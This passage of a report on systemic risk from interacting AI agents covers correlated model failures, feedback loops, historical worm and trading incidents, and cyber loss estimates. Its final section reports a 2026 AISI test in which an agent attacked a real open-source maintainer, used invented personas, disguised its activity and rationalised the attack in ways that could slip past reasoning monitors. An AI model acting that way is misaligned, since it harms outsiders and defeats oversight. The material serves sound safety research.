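| What the deployments share | Average losses a year | Standard deviation | Chance of 2,500 or more losses in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 10 | Practically zero |
| One of four models, with 2,500 users each | 100 | 497 | 3.9% |
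| A single model | 100 | 995 | 1% |

With four models instead of one, disastrous years come about four times as often, but nearly all of them cost $2.5 billion rather than $10 billion. This is better if companies and their insurers could survive the smaller loss but not the larger one.

Hammond and colleagues expect many agents to run on a small number of similar models, because few developers can afford to build the most advanced ones. Those developers also train on overlapping data, so four different models may be less varied than they appear. Experiments can measure how often different models make the same mistakes. A shared flaw also helps harm spread, because *q* is higher when the next system has the same weakness as the last. *Internet Quarantine*, by Moore, Shannon and colleagues, describes worms as exploiting this kind of uniformity.

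Safeguards can fail together too. If two automatic checks each miss 10 percent of harmful actions, and their misses are independent, only 1 percent get past both. But if both checks run on the same model and miss the same actions, 10 percent still get past, the same as with one check.

Past losses may give no warning of a flaw that many companies share. Suppose each of 10,000 companies has a 0.9 percent yearly chance of a loss from its own causes, and there is a 0.1 percent yearly chance of a shared flaw that hits them all. The average is about 100 losses a year. But ten years of records would, with 99 percent probability, show about 90 losses a year and no trace of the shared flaw. An insurer can't set a price from such records, which may help explain why some insurers have begun to exclude AI from ordinary policies.

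There are still good reasons to share a model. A supplier with 10,000 customers can learn from a fault at one of them and fix it for the rest, and it can afford more testing than any customer could. If this cuts the yearly chance of failure from 1 percent to 0.1 percent, the average yearly cost falls from $100 million to $10 million. The worst year still costs $10 billion, but it comes once in 1,000 years instead of once in 100. Each company is then right to choose the more reliable model, but has little reason to care that failures are correlated across companies. That correlation matters mainly to insurers, governments and anyone who depends on many of these companies at once.

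Hammond and colleagues suggest using a wider range of models, monitoring agents for correlated behaviour and introducing updates gradually. Gradual updates look cheapest. If a supplier sends a faulty update to 100 of the 10,000 deployments first, and the fault shows up there, the loss is at most $100 million.

### When every agent does its job

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed his theory of "normal accidents" after the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Perrow explains in *Accidents, Normal* that the accident resulted from four failures, three of which had happened before. Operators could easily have handled any one of them alone, but the combination produced instrument readings that were correct yet misleading. The operators followed their training, which made things worse, and over half the core melted.

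Perrow attributes such accidents to two properties occurring together. The first is complexity, which means that parts of the system can interact in ways nobody anticipated. A chemical plant that uses waste heat from one stage to warm an earlier stage is complex, unlike an assembly line. The second is tight coupling, which means that the steps can't wait or change order, and there are few substitutes if something breaks. A system can have one property without the other, as with a dam, which is tightly coupled but simple, or a university, which is complex but can have someone else take an absent lecturer's class. In a system with both, small failures can combine in ways that baffle the operators, and can spread before anyone works out what is happening. Perrow concludes that such accidents are rare but inevitable.

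Agents can create both properties in places that used to have neither. Suppose the tennis club's members have their own agents to pay their bills. The club's agent sends 43 reminders, and within a minute 43 identical payments reach the bank. The bank's fraud agent blocks them as suspicious. The club's agent finds no money in the account and sends firmer reminders. The members' agents try again from other accounts, which looks even more like fraud. Every agent has followed sensible instructions, so the treasurer could inspect any one of them and find no fault.

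Whether a disturbance in such a loop grows or fades depends on the loop's gain, the factor by which each trip round the loop multiplies the disturbance. It grows if the gain is above 1 and fades if the gain is below 1, the same threshold as for spread. Suppose one agent's reaction is 20 percent larger than whatever set it off, and a second agent's reaction is 10 percent smaller. The gain is 1.2 × 0.9 = 1.08, so the disturbance doubles in about nine trips. Those trips take over a week if a person handles one a day, and perhaps a few seconds if agents handle them all. If the second agent's reaction were 20 percent smaller instead, the gain would be 0.96 and the disturbance would fade. Testing the first agent alone can't distinguish the two cases.

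Hammond and colleagues point out that a system can work as intended locally while contributing to serious harm globally. They expect AI to make networks larger, because software is easy to copy, and faster and more densely connected, because general-purpose agents can deal with many kinds of system. Testing every combination soon becomes impractical, since 10 agents make 45 pairs and 1,000 agents make 499,500. Their main historical example is the stock market crash of May 2010, in which trading algorithms amplified a sudden fall.

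The survey also reports a small experiment on how errors build up along a chain. The researchers had GPT-3.5 rewrite 100 news articles repeatedly in different styles, such as for teenagers or with a humorous tone, and tested whether it could still answer factual questions about them. It answered about 96 percent correctly at the start and under 60 percent by the eighth rewrite. On average, each rewrite lost about 6 percent of the remaining correct answers, which an editor checking a single rewrite might well accept. GPT-3.5 is long out of date, so the particular rate is less useful than the way small losses accumulate.

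Agents can also interact badly because their owners want different things. *Two models for agentic AI* (Acemoglu, 2025) illustrates this with the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. An AI system trained to win will never swerve. If both drivers use such a system, they crash, even though each system did what its training rewarded.

This evidence shows that failures of interaction can happen, but gives little idea of how often. Hammond and colleagues say that most research on unstable dynamics has used small, abstract games and simple learning algorithms. As of February 2025, they knew of no case in which the most advanced AI systems had behaved chaotically in the mathematical sense, where tiny initial differences lead to very different outcomes.

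### Loosening the connections

Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, agree with Perrow about which properties are dangerous but reject his conclusion that accidents are inevitable. They say the only remedy he considered was redundancy (extra safety devices and backups), which does add complexity. At the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan in 1966, for example, a piece of zirconium installed as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. But engineers can also remove a hazard, simplify a design or loosen its connections. On this view, air traffic control is safe because its designers divided the sky into sectors with carefully controlled handovers, and because controllers keep aircraft far enough apart to leave time to correct a mistake. Engineers also don't have to foresee every accident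 to protect people from harm, just as ships carry lifeboats although nobody has listed every way a ship can sink.

The two sides disagree less than this suggests, since Perrow also lists redesign among the options, along with scaling dangerous systems back or abandoning them. He doubts organisations will choose redesign, because tight coupling is usually cheaper and faster. For AI agents, Hammond and colleagues propose enforced pauses, similar to Narayanan and Kapoor's circuit breakers, and limits on how many agents may interact. At the tennis club, a rule that the agent must wait a week between reminders would break the loop with almost no downside. A trading firm that pauses for a second may lose money to one that doesn't, so a regulator or an exchange would have to impose the pause on every firm.

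Perrow also gives two reasons for optimism. One is that catastrophes are unlikely, because many conditions must coincide. The 1984 gas leak at a chemical plant in Bhopal, India, killed between 4,000 and 10,000 people. The US government later counted 17 releases in the United States over 20 years that could have been as bad, but each lacked some condition for a catastrophe, such as a dangerous wind or a crowd nearby.

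The other reason is the "Y2K" problem, in which many computers mishandled the date at the start of 2000. Many failures occurred in cash machines, credit card systems, power plants and traffic lights, but they stayed isolated. Perrow credits the huge effort to repair software beforehand and the close watch everyone kept. He also concludes that the world was less tightly coupled than many had thought. Often there was another way to get something done, even if no engineer had planned it.

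It is unclear how far this still applies, because companies have since moved much of their computing to a few large cloud providers. Agents could strengthen the resilience Perrow describes by finding a substitute when a service fails. The danger is that thousands of them may choose the same substitute at once.

### From a local failure to a catastrophe

*Agentic AI Could Improve Everything or Cascade into Doom* (Lichfield, 2025), a Bloomberg column that the security expert Bruce Schneier republished on his website, opens with a fictional cascade, a failure in one system that causes failures in others connected to it. In July 2028, a minor bug disables a major internet provider, and its customers' agents automatically rent servers from other cloud firms. Agents at those firms mistake the flood of requests for a cyberattack and shut out new customers. Companies switch to servers on their own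 premises, demand for electricity jumps, and the power utilities' agents impose rolling blackouts. Driverless cars that have lost their connection pull over and block ambulances. Meanwhile, trading agents belonging to millions of small investors react to the turmoil and to one another. Hundreds of people die in the scenario.

Lichfield admits that experts could quibble with the details, but says his point is the unpredictability. He thinks companies and consultants focus on the risk of a single agent going wrong because organisations will pay for protection against it, while protecting the whole system is a job for governments, which have barely begun to discuss it. His argument is a reasonable case for research, but it is not evidence that such a cascade is likely.

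Sienicki and Sienicki set a stricter test. A claim of catastrophe must state what would trigger the catastrophe, how the harm would spread through dependencies that really exist, and why each barrier along the way would fail. Each step needs its own argument, and evidence for one step doesn't support the others. They mention theoretical work in which interdependent networks are more fragile than the same networks considered separately, but add that applying it to real infrastructure requires evidence about the actual dependencies and protections.

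The trigger in Lichfield's story is fairly plausible, since he based it on real internet outages in October and November 2025. Defensive software could also plausibly mistake a rush of new customers for an attack. The blackout is less convincing. When work moves from a cloud provider's servers to a company's own, total demand for electricity need not rise much, although it might in some places. Closing all the markets acts as a barrier in the story and helps to restore order.

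A sequence of uncertain events is less likely than any one of them. If each of six steps has a 50 percent chance of following from the one before, the chance of the whole sequence is about 1.6 percent. That figure covers only one path, and there may be many others. It also depends heavily on the probabilities chosen, rising to 26 percent if each step has an 80 percent chance. Anyone using such a calculation has to justify those probabilities, and Sienicki and Sienicki don't estimate the probability of extinction.

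Other writers on systemic risk also need to show how particular mechanisms lead to harm. *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) describes a future in which several harms, such as disinformation and concentrated wealth, make one another worse, and it too defines a threat model as a rigorous exploration of particular mechanisms. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) gives the example of a mistake in an AI-run electricity grid that blacks out a large area and brings society to a halt. One of the mechanisms it examines is much narrower, with trading agents following one another and making the energy market volatile. That volatility would cause a blackout only if the grid's operators and protective equipment also failed, and the blackout would halt society only if it outlasted the backup generators and their fuel deliveries.

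Sienicki and Sienicki set an even higher standard for claims of human extinction. People live in many places and circumstances, so anyone making such a claim has to explain why nobody could survive and adapt, even after an unprecedented disaster. A cascade that closed every bank and data centre for a month would be terrible, but it would not meet that standard.

Reassuring claims need the same detail. Someone who says people can always switch off the data centre should be able to say who would notice the problem, who would have the authority to act, and which hospitals and power companies rely on the same machines.

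## The record of worms, trading errors and faulty updates

Software caused damage faster than people could respond long before AI agents existed. The five cases below involved programs much simpler than today's agents, so they give some idea of the damage that speed and scale can do on their own. Costs are in dollars, not adjusted for inflation. Those for Slammer, NotPetya and CrowdStrike are published estimates selected by Johansmeyer (2026) in *Rewriting History*.

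| Case | Time to damage | Time to stop | Reach | Cost | How people undid it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slammer worm, January 2003 | 10 minutes to infect 90 percent of vulnerable computers | About an hour to filter its traffic, too late to limit infections | At least 75,000 computers worldwide | $1 billion | Restarted and patched the computers |
| Flash Crash, May 2010 | 5 minutes for a 5 percent fall | A five-second pause, 13 minutes after the selling began | US markets, with extreme prices in over 300 securities | Mostly transfers between traders | Prices recovered, and exchanges cancelled the most extreme trades |
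| Knight Capital, August 2012 | About $10 million lost per minute | 45 minutes | One firm's orders, in 154 US stocks | $460 million | Knight bore the loss |
| NotPetya, June 2017 | About a day to reach 65 countries | No central way to stop it | Organisations in at least 65 countries | $10 billion | Rebuilt computers and restored data from backups |
| CrowdStrike update, July 2024 | Computers crashed soon after receiving it | 78 minutes to withdraw it | About 8.5 million Windows computers worldwide | $1.7 billion | Repaired many computers by hand |

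### Slammer and the nuclear plant

Slammer appeared just before 05:30 UTC on 25 January 2003. It exploited a flaw in Microsoft's database software for which the company had released a patch six months earlier. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003), in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*, estimate that the number of infected computers doubled every 8.5 seconds during the first minute. At that pace, one infected computer would become 75,000 in less than two and a half minutes. The actual spread took longer, partly because the worm's own traffic soon clogged the network.

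Code Red, a worm from 2001, doubled every 37 minutes and would have needed about ten hours to grow as much as Slammer did. Both worms found victims by trying internet addresses at random, but Code Red had to wait for a reply from each address before it could send itself there. Slammer didn't have to wait because it fitted into a single packet of 404 bytes. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) estimates that the average infected computer sent about 4,000 packets a second early in the worm's spread.

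Within an hour, many network operators began blocking the port (the numbered channel) that Slammer used. This relieved the congestion but did not limit the spread, because almost every vulnerable computer already had the worm. Slammer was also an easy case for defenders, because they could easily recognise its packets and little important traffic used that port. Moore and colleagues point out that if Slammer had used the port for ordinary web traffic, blocking it could have done more harm than the worm.

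Slammer carried no destructive instructions, but its flood of packets led to cancelled flights, failed cash machines and trouble at an emergency call centre in Bellevue, Washington. The worm existed only in a computer's memory, so a restart removed it, and the patch prevented reinfection.

The worm also got into Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant in Ohio. The owner's firewall blocked the port, but a consultant's connection bypassed the firewall. According to the NRC (2003), the plant lost its safety parameter display, which summarises the reactor's condition for the operators, for 4 hours and 50 minutes, and another monitoring computer for just over six hours. The systems that control and protect the reactor kept working. OODA Loop (2003), a security news site, reported that the display had an analogue backup that the worm could not affect. The reactor had already been offline for almost a year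 because of a hole in its lid.

It seems too strong to call the case a near miss, as is sometimes done, but it shows that a problem unrelated to nuclear power can get into a plant through a contractor's cable. The display failed about 16 hours after the worm first appeared, so Slammer's record speed hardly mattered. The plant's computer engineers had gone six months without learning of the patch.

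### Two trading failures

On 6 May 2010, a mutual fund company used a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, which track the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the official finding that the program was set to make up 9 percent of the previous minute's trading, whatever the price. It therefore sold faster whenever trading rose, even if its own sales had caused the rise. Standing offers to buy fell from about 100,000 contracts that morning to about 1,000 by 2:45 p.m., and by then the price had dropped 5 percent in five minutes.

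The exchange's software then paused trading in the contract for five seconds, which gave buyers enough time to come back. Prices stabilised as soon as trading resumed, and by 3:08 they had nearly returned to their earlier level. Nobody had to find and stop the original cause, the fund's program, which went on selling for several minutes after the pause.

Individual shares had no common pause, and many of them kept falling. Some trading firms told investigators from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator, that they pulled out because they had reached their own limits on risk or losses. Others said they could not tell whether the prices on their screens were real (Berman, 2010, *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash*). Pulling out was sensible for each firm, but together they left the market with very few buyers. At one point shares in the consumer goods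 company Procter & Gamble were down 36 percent. The SEC later approved a trial of shared circuit breakers, which paused trading in a share whenever its price moved by 10 percent within five minutes.

The exchanges could undo only part of the damage. According to the SEC, they agreed to cancel trades at prices at least 60 percent away from those at 2:40. More than 20,000 trades met that test, but those at Procter & Gamble's lowest price did not, so those sales stood. To work out what had happened, Berman's colleagues spent three months assembling the records of share orders from a crash that lasted about half an hour.

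An internal error alone caused the trading failure at Knight Capital, a large American broker. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the error to a technician who copied new code to only seven of eight servers. The eighth still held an old routine that Knight had stopped using in 2003. When trading opened on 1 August 2012, the setting that turned on the new feature on the other seven servers turned on the old routine on the eighth. That routine could no longer count the shares it had already bought or sold, so it kept sending orders and turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades.

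Knight's staff had several chances to prevent or limit this. An internal system sent them 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened, but nobody had set these up as alarms or acted on them. During the 45 minutes of faulty trading, staff tried removing the new code from the seven good servers, which then began to make the same error. In the earlier formula for steady damage, this attempt to shorten *T* raised *r*.

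An automatic limit would have worked better. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares accumulated, but had not connected that limit to anything that could stop an order. In 45 minutes, the firm built up positions of about $6.65 billion. At that average rate, the account would have passed its limit in about a second.

Knight's loss was permanent, and the firm merged with another trading firm within a year. Some other traders got better prices because of Knight's mistake, and a transfer of money is a smaller loss to the economy as a whole than the destruction of a factory.

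### Two harmful updates

NotPetya and the CrowdStrike outage both arrived through software updates, which companies rely on for repairs. NotPetya was an attack that began in Ukraine through a tampered update to a tax program. It spread through company networks and made the contents of computers unreadable. No single switch would have stopped it, so each organisation had to disconnect its own machines. The shipping company Maersk reinstalled about 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs in around ten days.

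CrowdStrike, a security company, sent out a faulty update that crashed Windows computers, and withdrew it after 78 minutes. The withdrawal protected computers that had not yet received the update. But many computers that already had it could no longer start properly, so they could not download the correction, and staff had to repair them one at a time. A gradual release would probably have exposed the fault before most customers had the update.

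The CrowdStrike outage cost less than the number of airports and hospitals in the news that day might suggest. One analytics firm estimated the losses at $5.4 billion and another at $1 billion to $3 billion, with a best estimate of $1.7 billion. Johansmeyer, in *Recent cyber catastrophes show an intensifying trend*, prefers the lower figure, partly because insurers told him that total losses were not far above the insured ones. For NotPetya, he uses the White House's estimate of $10 billion and rejects a published range of $3 billion to $57 billion as too wide to be useful.

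### The comparison with natural disasters

These events were fast, and several crossed borders, but cyber catastrophes have cost far less in total than natural disasters. Johansmeyer (2024), in *Why Natural Catastrophes Will Always Be Worse than Cyber Catastrophes*, counts 21 cyber catastrophes since 1998, with total losses of $310.4 billion. Natural disasters cost about $4.3 trillion from 1998 to 2021, nearly 14 times as much. A wide reach does not by itself make an event expensive. The ransomware WannaCry infected computers in around 150 countries in 2017 and cost about $4 billion by his estimate, while Hurricane Ian did most of its damage in Florida and the Carolinas and cost around $100 billion.

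Johansmeyer is a doctoral researcher who also works in the reinsurance industry, which insures insurers. He used to run a service that tracks insured losses from disasters. His industry work gives him unusually good access to people who know what the losses were, though reinsurers have a stake in whether such losses look insurable.

His 2026 paper brings the list to 24 events, which together cost about $356 billion in 2025 dollars. Each event had to have cost at least $800 million in 2025 dollars and affected a significant number of victims. He chose the $800 million threshold over $1 billion because it added two events to a short list. He collected 93 public estimates from 20 sources and selected one figure per event, averaging the estimates where they agreed and otherwise relying on his own judgement of the sources. He calls his figure for the 1998 Chernobyl virus "loosely ring-fenced guesswork".

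The damage estimates are rough. For MyDoom, a 2004 email worm, they range from $4 billion to $38.5 billion, and he uses $38 billion. Several of his largest figures follow those of the security firm mi2g, which critics accused of spreading fear. If mi2g exaggerated, the gap between cyber and natural disasters is wider than he says.

His claim that cyber catastrophes have become less severe calls for some caution because it depends partly on which loss estimates he chose. About 82 percent of the losses date from 1998 to 2004. He chose figures near the top of the range for several of the big early events, but near the bottom for CrowdStrike and MOVEit, a 2023 attack on file-transfer software. Using the highest estimates for those two would add only $18.5 billion and reduce the early share to 78 percent. The choice of estimate for NotPetya makes more difference. The rejected estimate of $57 billion,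 about $74 billion in 2025 dollars, would make it the costliest event on the list if correct.

The list also leaves out attacks on a single victim, however expensive. The Knight loss would fail both tests. Some of the apparent decline may reflect a shift in crime from worms that hit many victims to extortion of one company at a time. That would be a problem for anyone using the list to measure all digital harm, which Johansmeyer does not claim to do.

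Still, errors of this kind seem unlikely to reverse the comparison. In *Putting the Cyber Threat in Perspective*, Johansmeyer (2025) estimates that the four catastrophes of 2023 and 2024 cost a total of $8 billion to $10 billion, but his 2026 table gives $5.3 billion for the same four. Natural disasters cost $598 billion in those two years.

### Why digital damage is often easier to undo

Johansmeyer explains the gap mainly by reversibility, meaning how fully, how quickly and at what cost people can undo damage. His best example compares a 2015 cyberattack, which cut off electricity to 230,000 people in Ukraine for up to six hours, with Hurricane Ida, which left 1.1 million people in Louisiana without power for more than a week in 2021. The storm destroyed over 22,000 poles and 5,261 transformers, and crews had to bring replacement parts to each site, sometimes through debris. After a cyberattack,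 the equipment is often intact and repairs are concentrated in fewer places.

Johansmeyer (2025), in *Lights Out*, applies the same reasoning to predictions of much worse attacks. In a 2015 scenario from the insurance market Lloyd's of London, a cyberattack cut off power to 93 million Americans, at a cost of $243 billion to over $1 trillion. A blackout in 2003 affected about 50 million people and cost under $10 billion, so the scenario involves at least 24 times the loss with fewer than twice as many people affected. That could happen if the power stayed off for weeks, but anyone predicting this would have to explain why engineers could not restore it sooner. Johansmeyer also searched a database of 873 cyber operations from 2005 to 2023 and found only eight that destroyed data or caused sabotage in the energy sector.

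The five cases support him in part. Restarting a machine removed Slammer, and the E-mini price recovered in less than half an hour. CrowdStrike fits less well, because technicians had to fix machines individually, much as line crews do with poles, though they did not need to replace them. Knight could easily fix its software but could not recover the money it had lost. Reversibility therefore depends on what an action changes. A company can't make information secret again once strangers have read it, and it may be unable to recover a payment that the recipient has spent.

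### How much a short record can tell us

Even an accurate list of past losses may be a poor guide to the largest possible one. Measuring 24 adults gives a fair idea of how tall people get, because heights vary so little. Losses from many kinds of disaster, however, are heavy-tailed, which means that very large events are rare but not rare enough to ignore, and a few of them can make up much of the total. In Johansmeyer's data, two of the 24 events, SoBig and MyDoom, account for 41 percent of all losses. At the end of 2002, the largest loss on the list would have been about $40 billion. Within 14 months, both SoBig and MyDoom had cost over $70 billion.

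The record also covers only 27 years. If a trillion-dollar cyber catastrophe happened once every 27 years on average, there would be a 37 percent chance of seeing none in that time. The chance would fall to 5 percent only if one happened every nine years. The lack of a trillion-dollar event is therefore good evidence that such events are not frequent, but it does little to rule out one or two a century.

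The sizes of the events hint at an upper limit. Ten of the 24 cost more than $8 billion, and none cost more than $80 billion. Under a power law, the simplest heavy-tailed pattern, the same fraction of events remains each time the size threshold rises tenfold, so about four of the ten should have cost more than $80 billion. But Johansmeyer says smaller events attract less publicity, so his list probably misses some of them. If it does, the fraction that become very large is lower than it looks, and the absence of any above $80 billion is less surprising.

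In *The Economic Impact of Extreme Cyber Risks*, the insurance economist Martin Eling and two colleagues say that past losses are a poor guide because data are sparse, some victims hide their losses, and attackers keep changing their methods. They instead modelled six scenarios for the United States. They assumed how much of a sector would stop working and how quickly it would recover, then calculated the effect on other sectors that depend on it. The largest loss was $62 billion, or 0.3 percent of the country's annual output, from an attack on hospitals. Eling considers losses of that size insurable.

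So rejecting Johansmeyer's method does not necessarily lead to a frightening estimate. But the estimate for the hospital scenario ranges from $6.2 billion to $62.1 billion, mostly because of uncertainty about recovery. It also assumes that hospitals recover within two to three weeks, so it can't be evidence that recovery will be quick. Eling's team took its scenarios from earlier studies, and nobody has shown that these include the worst possible case.

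### What changes when the software can adapt

In all five cases, each program kept doing the same thing. Slammer sent the same packet to the same port until someone blocked it or restarted the computer. Errors in its random number generator kept each copy from trying large parts of the internet, and it could not detect or correct them. Knight's router repeated one mistake millions of times. Once people found the cause and applied a remedy, the remedy kept working.

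An AI agent could respond to what defenders do. If they block one port, it might move to ordinary web traffic, which they can't block as easily. If they cancel a password, it might use another it had saved. It might also stop and wait. Slammer's constant traffic made it easy to find, but Moore and colleagues warned in 2003 that a worm that went quiet after ten minutes could stay hidden on tens of thousands of machines, and that it might take days just to identify the attack.

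An agent that adapts can make recovery take longer, even if the damage to each system is just as reversible. Johansmeyer writes that the economic effects of cyberattacks depend largely on time. Suppose an agent has disabled 1,000 systems and staff can restore 100 a day. If the systems stay restored, the work takes ten days. If the agent gets back into 60 a day, staff gain only 40 a day and need 25 days. If it gets back into 100 a day, they make no progress until they shut it out.

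The record includes some adaptation. People wrote the malware on Johansmeyer's list and could change tactics or release a new version when defenders caught up. Defenders have survived such opponents for decades, but in these events they have not faced software that works out its own response to a countermeasure within minutes, on thousands of systems at once. Defenders may have agents too, and those could find faults and restore systems faster than Knight's staff or CrowdStrike's customers did. Past losses can't show whether attackers or defenders would gain more from agents.

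Agents differ from these programs in two other ways that affect how much of the damage people can undo. Unlike Slammer, an agent may hold valid credentials, so stopping its harmful actions may mean stopping normal work as well. An agent can also choose what to damage, which Slammer did not do. An agent with access to both a company's files and its backups could delete the backups first, whether because an attacker told it to or because it misunderstood an instruction to free up space.

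An agent still lacks the physical force of a hurricane. It cannot reach copies of data on a disconnected disk, and most of the computers it disrupts will still be usable afterwards. The argument that the damage can be reversed remains strong where organisations keep such copies and can shut the agent out. It is much weaker where an agent can reach the backups, move money that nobody can recover, or control equipment that breaks when run outside its limits.

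## Controlled tests of AI agents

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a routine exercise on its computers. An agent that couldn't find a way to its goal tried to attack people unconnected with the exercise.

### The AI Security Institute's test

AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs, using seven models, in which agents had to find a protected piece of data in one of two simulated computer networks. The testers wanted to measure the most the models could do, so they allowed access to the open internet and switched off the filters that developers normally use to block hacking.

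In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Most of the 19 actions were part of one sustained effort by Mythos 5.

In that effort, the agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It invented several people and used their accounts to press the maintainer to accept the change. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered coming back under a new name. The maintainer refused the code. A member of the public who suspected the code was malicious opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI found no resulting harm, but says that in several cases the agent came close to succeeding and the outcome depended on people being careful.

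The activity began on 25 July, but the alert came only on the morning of 28 July, when general security monitoring picked up unusual traffic. Staff then ended all the runs and isolated the machines within about an hour, roughly three days after the activity began. Nobody was watching the exercise itself as it ran, so intercepting the activity depended largely on the targets. Ciaran Martin, former head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, said in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* that missing monitoring was the common failure in this and several similar incidents.

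### Ten runs in 122

Ten of 122 runs is 8.2 percent, with a 95 percent interval of roughly 4.5 to 14.4 percent. The interval accounts only for chance, giving a plausible range for the long-run rate if AISI repeated the same exercise many times with the same mix of models. Even for that, it is probably too narrow, because it treats the runs as independent, although some agents used accounts and instructions that an earlier agent had left behind.

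The overall rate of unsanctioned actions depends heavily on the mix of models tested. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5, or 21 percent. GPT-5.6 Sol took them in one of 35 runs, or 3 percent, and the other five models took none in the remaining 44. Without Mythos 5, the overall rate would have been 1.3 percent.

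The test conditions were also very unusual. The agents had a hacking task, an open internet connection and no filters. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it had to exceed its limits to solve the task. Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents* points out that the testers had not told the agents what they must not do on the internet. None of these conditions apply to an agent that reminds tennis players about their fees. The 8.2 percent figure is also a rate per run, and each run includes many actions, so it can't be used as *p*, the chance that a single action is harmful.

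Anthropic had Claude review 9.2 million transcripts that an earlier scan had flagged for signs of internet access. Claude found four incidents, all of which Anthropic already knew about, and no others as severe.

### Changing one thing at a time

AISI then tried to find out why Mythos 5 had behaved as it did. Long-running agents periodically replace the record of their work with a summary and continue from that. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) took the summary from just before the attack on the open-source project, edited it and let the agent continue. A simulator answered the agent's commands, so nothing reached the internet.

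The researchers added up to 16 pieces of information to the summary, indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise and that the internet was real. With all 16 included, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 trials. When the researchers instead stopped the agent and asked it about the attack, it usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. After they added a section explicitly telling the agent not to attack, it continued in only 3 of 25 trials.

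These trials are much stronger evidence about causes than the original incident, because they differed only in the added section. The explicit rule prevented most of the attacks, while information about who would get hurt prevented none. A clear prohibition might therefore have helped in July, but the rule still failed 3 times in 25, which is a poor record for a rule that a stranger's computer depends on. It might have worked better in the user's instructions, where such rules normally belong.

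The result bears on a disagreement between two researchers who commented on the incident. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute told Scientific American. Like Singh, she thinks talk of "going rogue" hides the part people play. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, is more worried that agents from several developers keep choosing routes that nobody authorised, even though the companies have billions of dollars at stake in preventing it. The effect of the explicit rule supports Mitchell, since people had failed to take a simple precaution. The 25 attacks in 25 trials support Hobbhahn, because the task did not require the agent to ignore what it had learned about its target.

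Mythos 5 often justified the attack by claiming that the maintainer was simulated. One common reason was that the project contained a settings file for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers' projects also have one. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of bad argument, all of which favoured carrying on. Such arguments make interception harder, because an automatic monitor that reads an agent's reasoning may find a plausible excuse there and let the action through. According to the same investigation, one of Anthropic's monitors would probably have missed an earlier incident for this reason, so a search that finds only four incidents may have missed others.

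The researchers also built 100 simulated hacking exercises to see how common the behaviour was. Each began with a summary of failed attempts and offered a chance to attack an outsider.

| Model | Runs with an attempt to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason in the model's reasoning for not going ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of bounds or harmful |
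| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Mythos 5 went further more often in this test than in the July test, when only 21 percent of its runs included any unsanctioned action. A model's rates can differ greatly between two tests of the same kind of behaviour.

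Neither GPT-5.5 nor Opus 5.5 attacked, but their reasons differed. GPT-5.5 mostly held back because an attack looked impractical, so it might go ahead where an attack is easier. Opus 5.5 mostly held back because an attack was out of bounds, which is more reassuring. But Anthropic's newer models also raised the possibility that their alignment (whether they respect the limits people set) was being tested much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2 percent of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell how much of the improvement comes from better behaviour rather than better recognition of tests. GPT-6 Astra is also hard to judge, because in 89 percent of runs it correctly stated that the results of its commands were fabricated. It might act differently on a real network.

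### How often models make the same mistake

Using a mix of models may protect less against correlated failure than the wide variation in their rates suggests. The evidence for this comes from simpler tests in which many models answer the same questions.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared how 71 models answered about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average. Random picks among the three wrong answers would agree a third of the time. In a second collection, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, the models agreed 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent for random picks. Models from the same developer agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even from different developers. Companies that each choose the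 best model available may therefore end up with models that make similar mistakes.

Neither percentage is the correlation *ρ* in the earlier calculation of losses, because Kim and colleagues looked only at questions that both models got wrong, while *ρ* depends on how often both models are wrong together. Random guessing is also a low baseline, because many exam questions include an especially tempting wrong answer that two students may both choose independently.

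*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) measures joint failure more directly. All 67 models failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2 percent. A standard statistical model, set to match how often pairs of models fail together, predicts only 2.6 percent. An insurer using this statistical model would therefore underestimate the chance of all the models failing at once by half. However, 17 is a small number, and a few problems with wrong official answers would also show up as joint failures. In a set of multiple-choice science questions, the study found almost none that every model got wrong.

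Coding tests are more relevant to agents than exam questions are, because agents write and run code. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) summarises a study by Nogueira and colleagues, who had twelve models write programs for 224 problems. Programs by different models failed the same tests far more often than if their failures had been independent. As a result, taking a majority vote among five programs improved reliability by less than half as much as it would have with independent failures, though the improvement may still be worth the expense.

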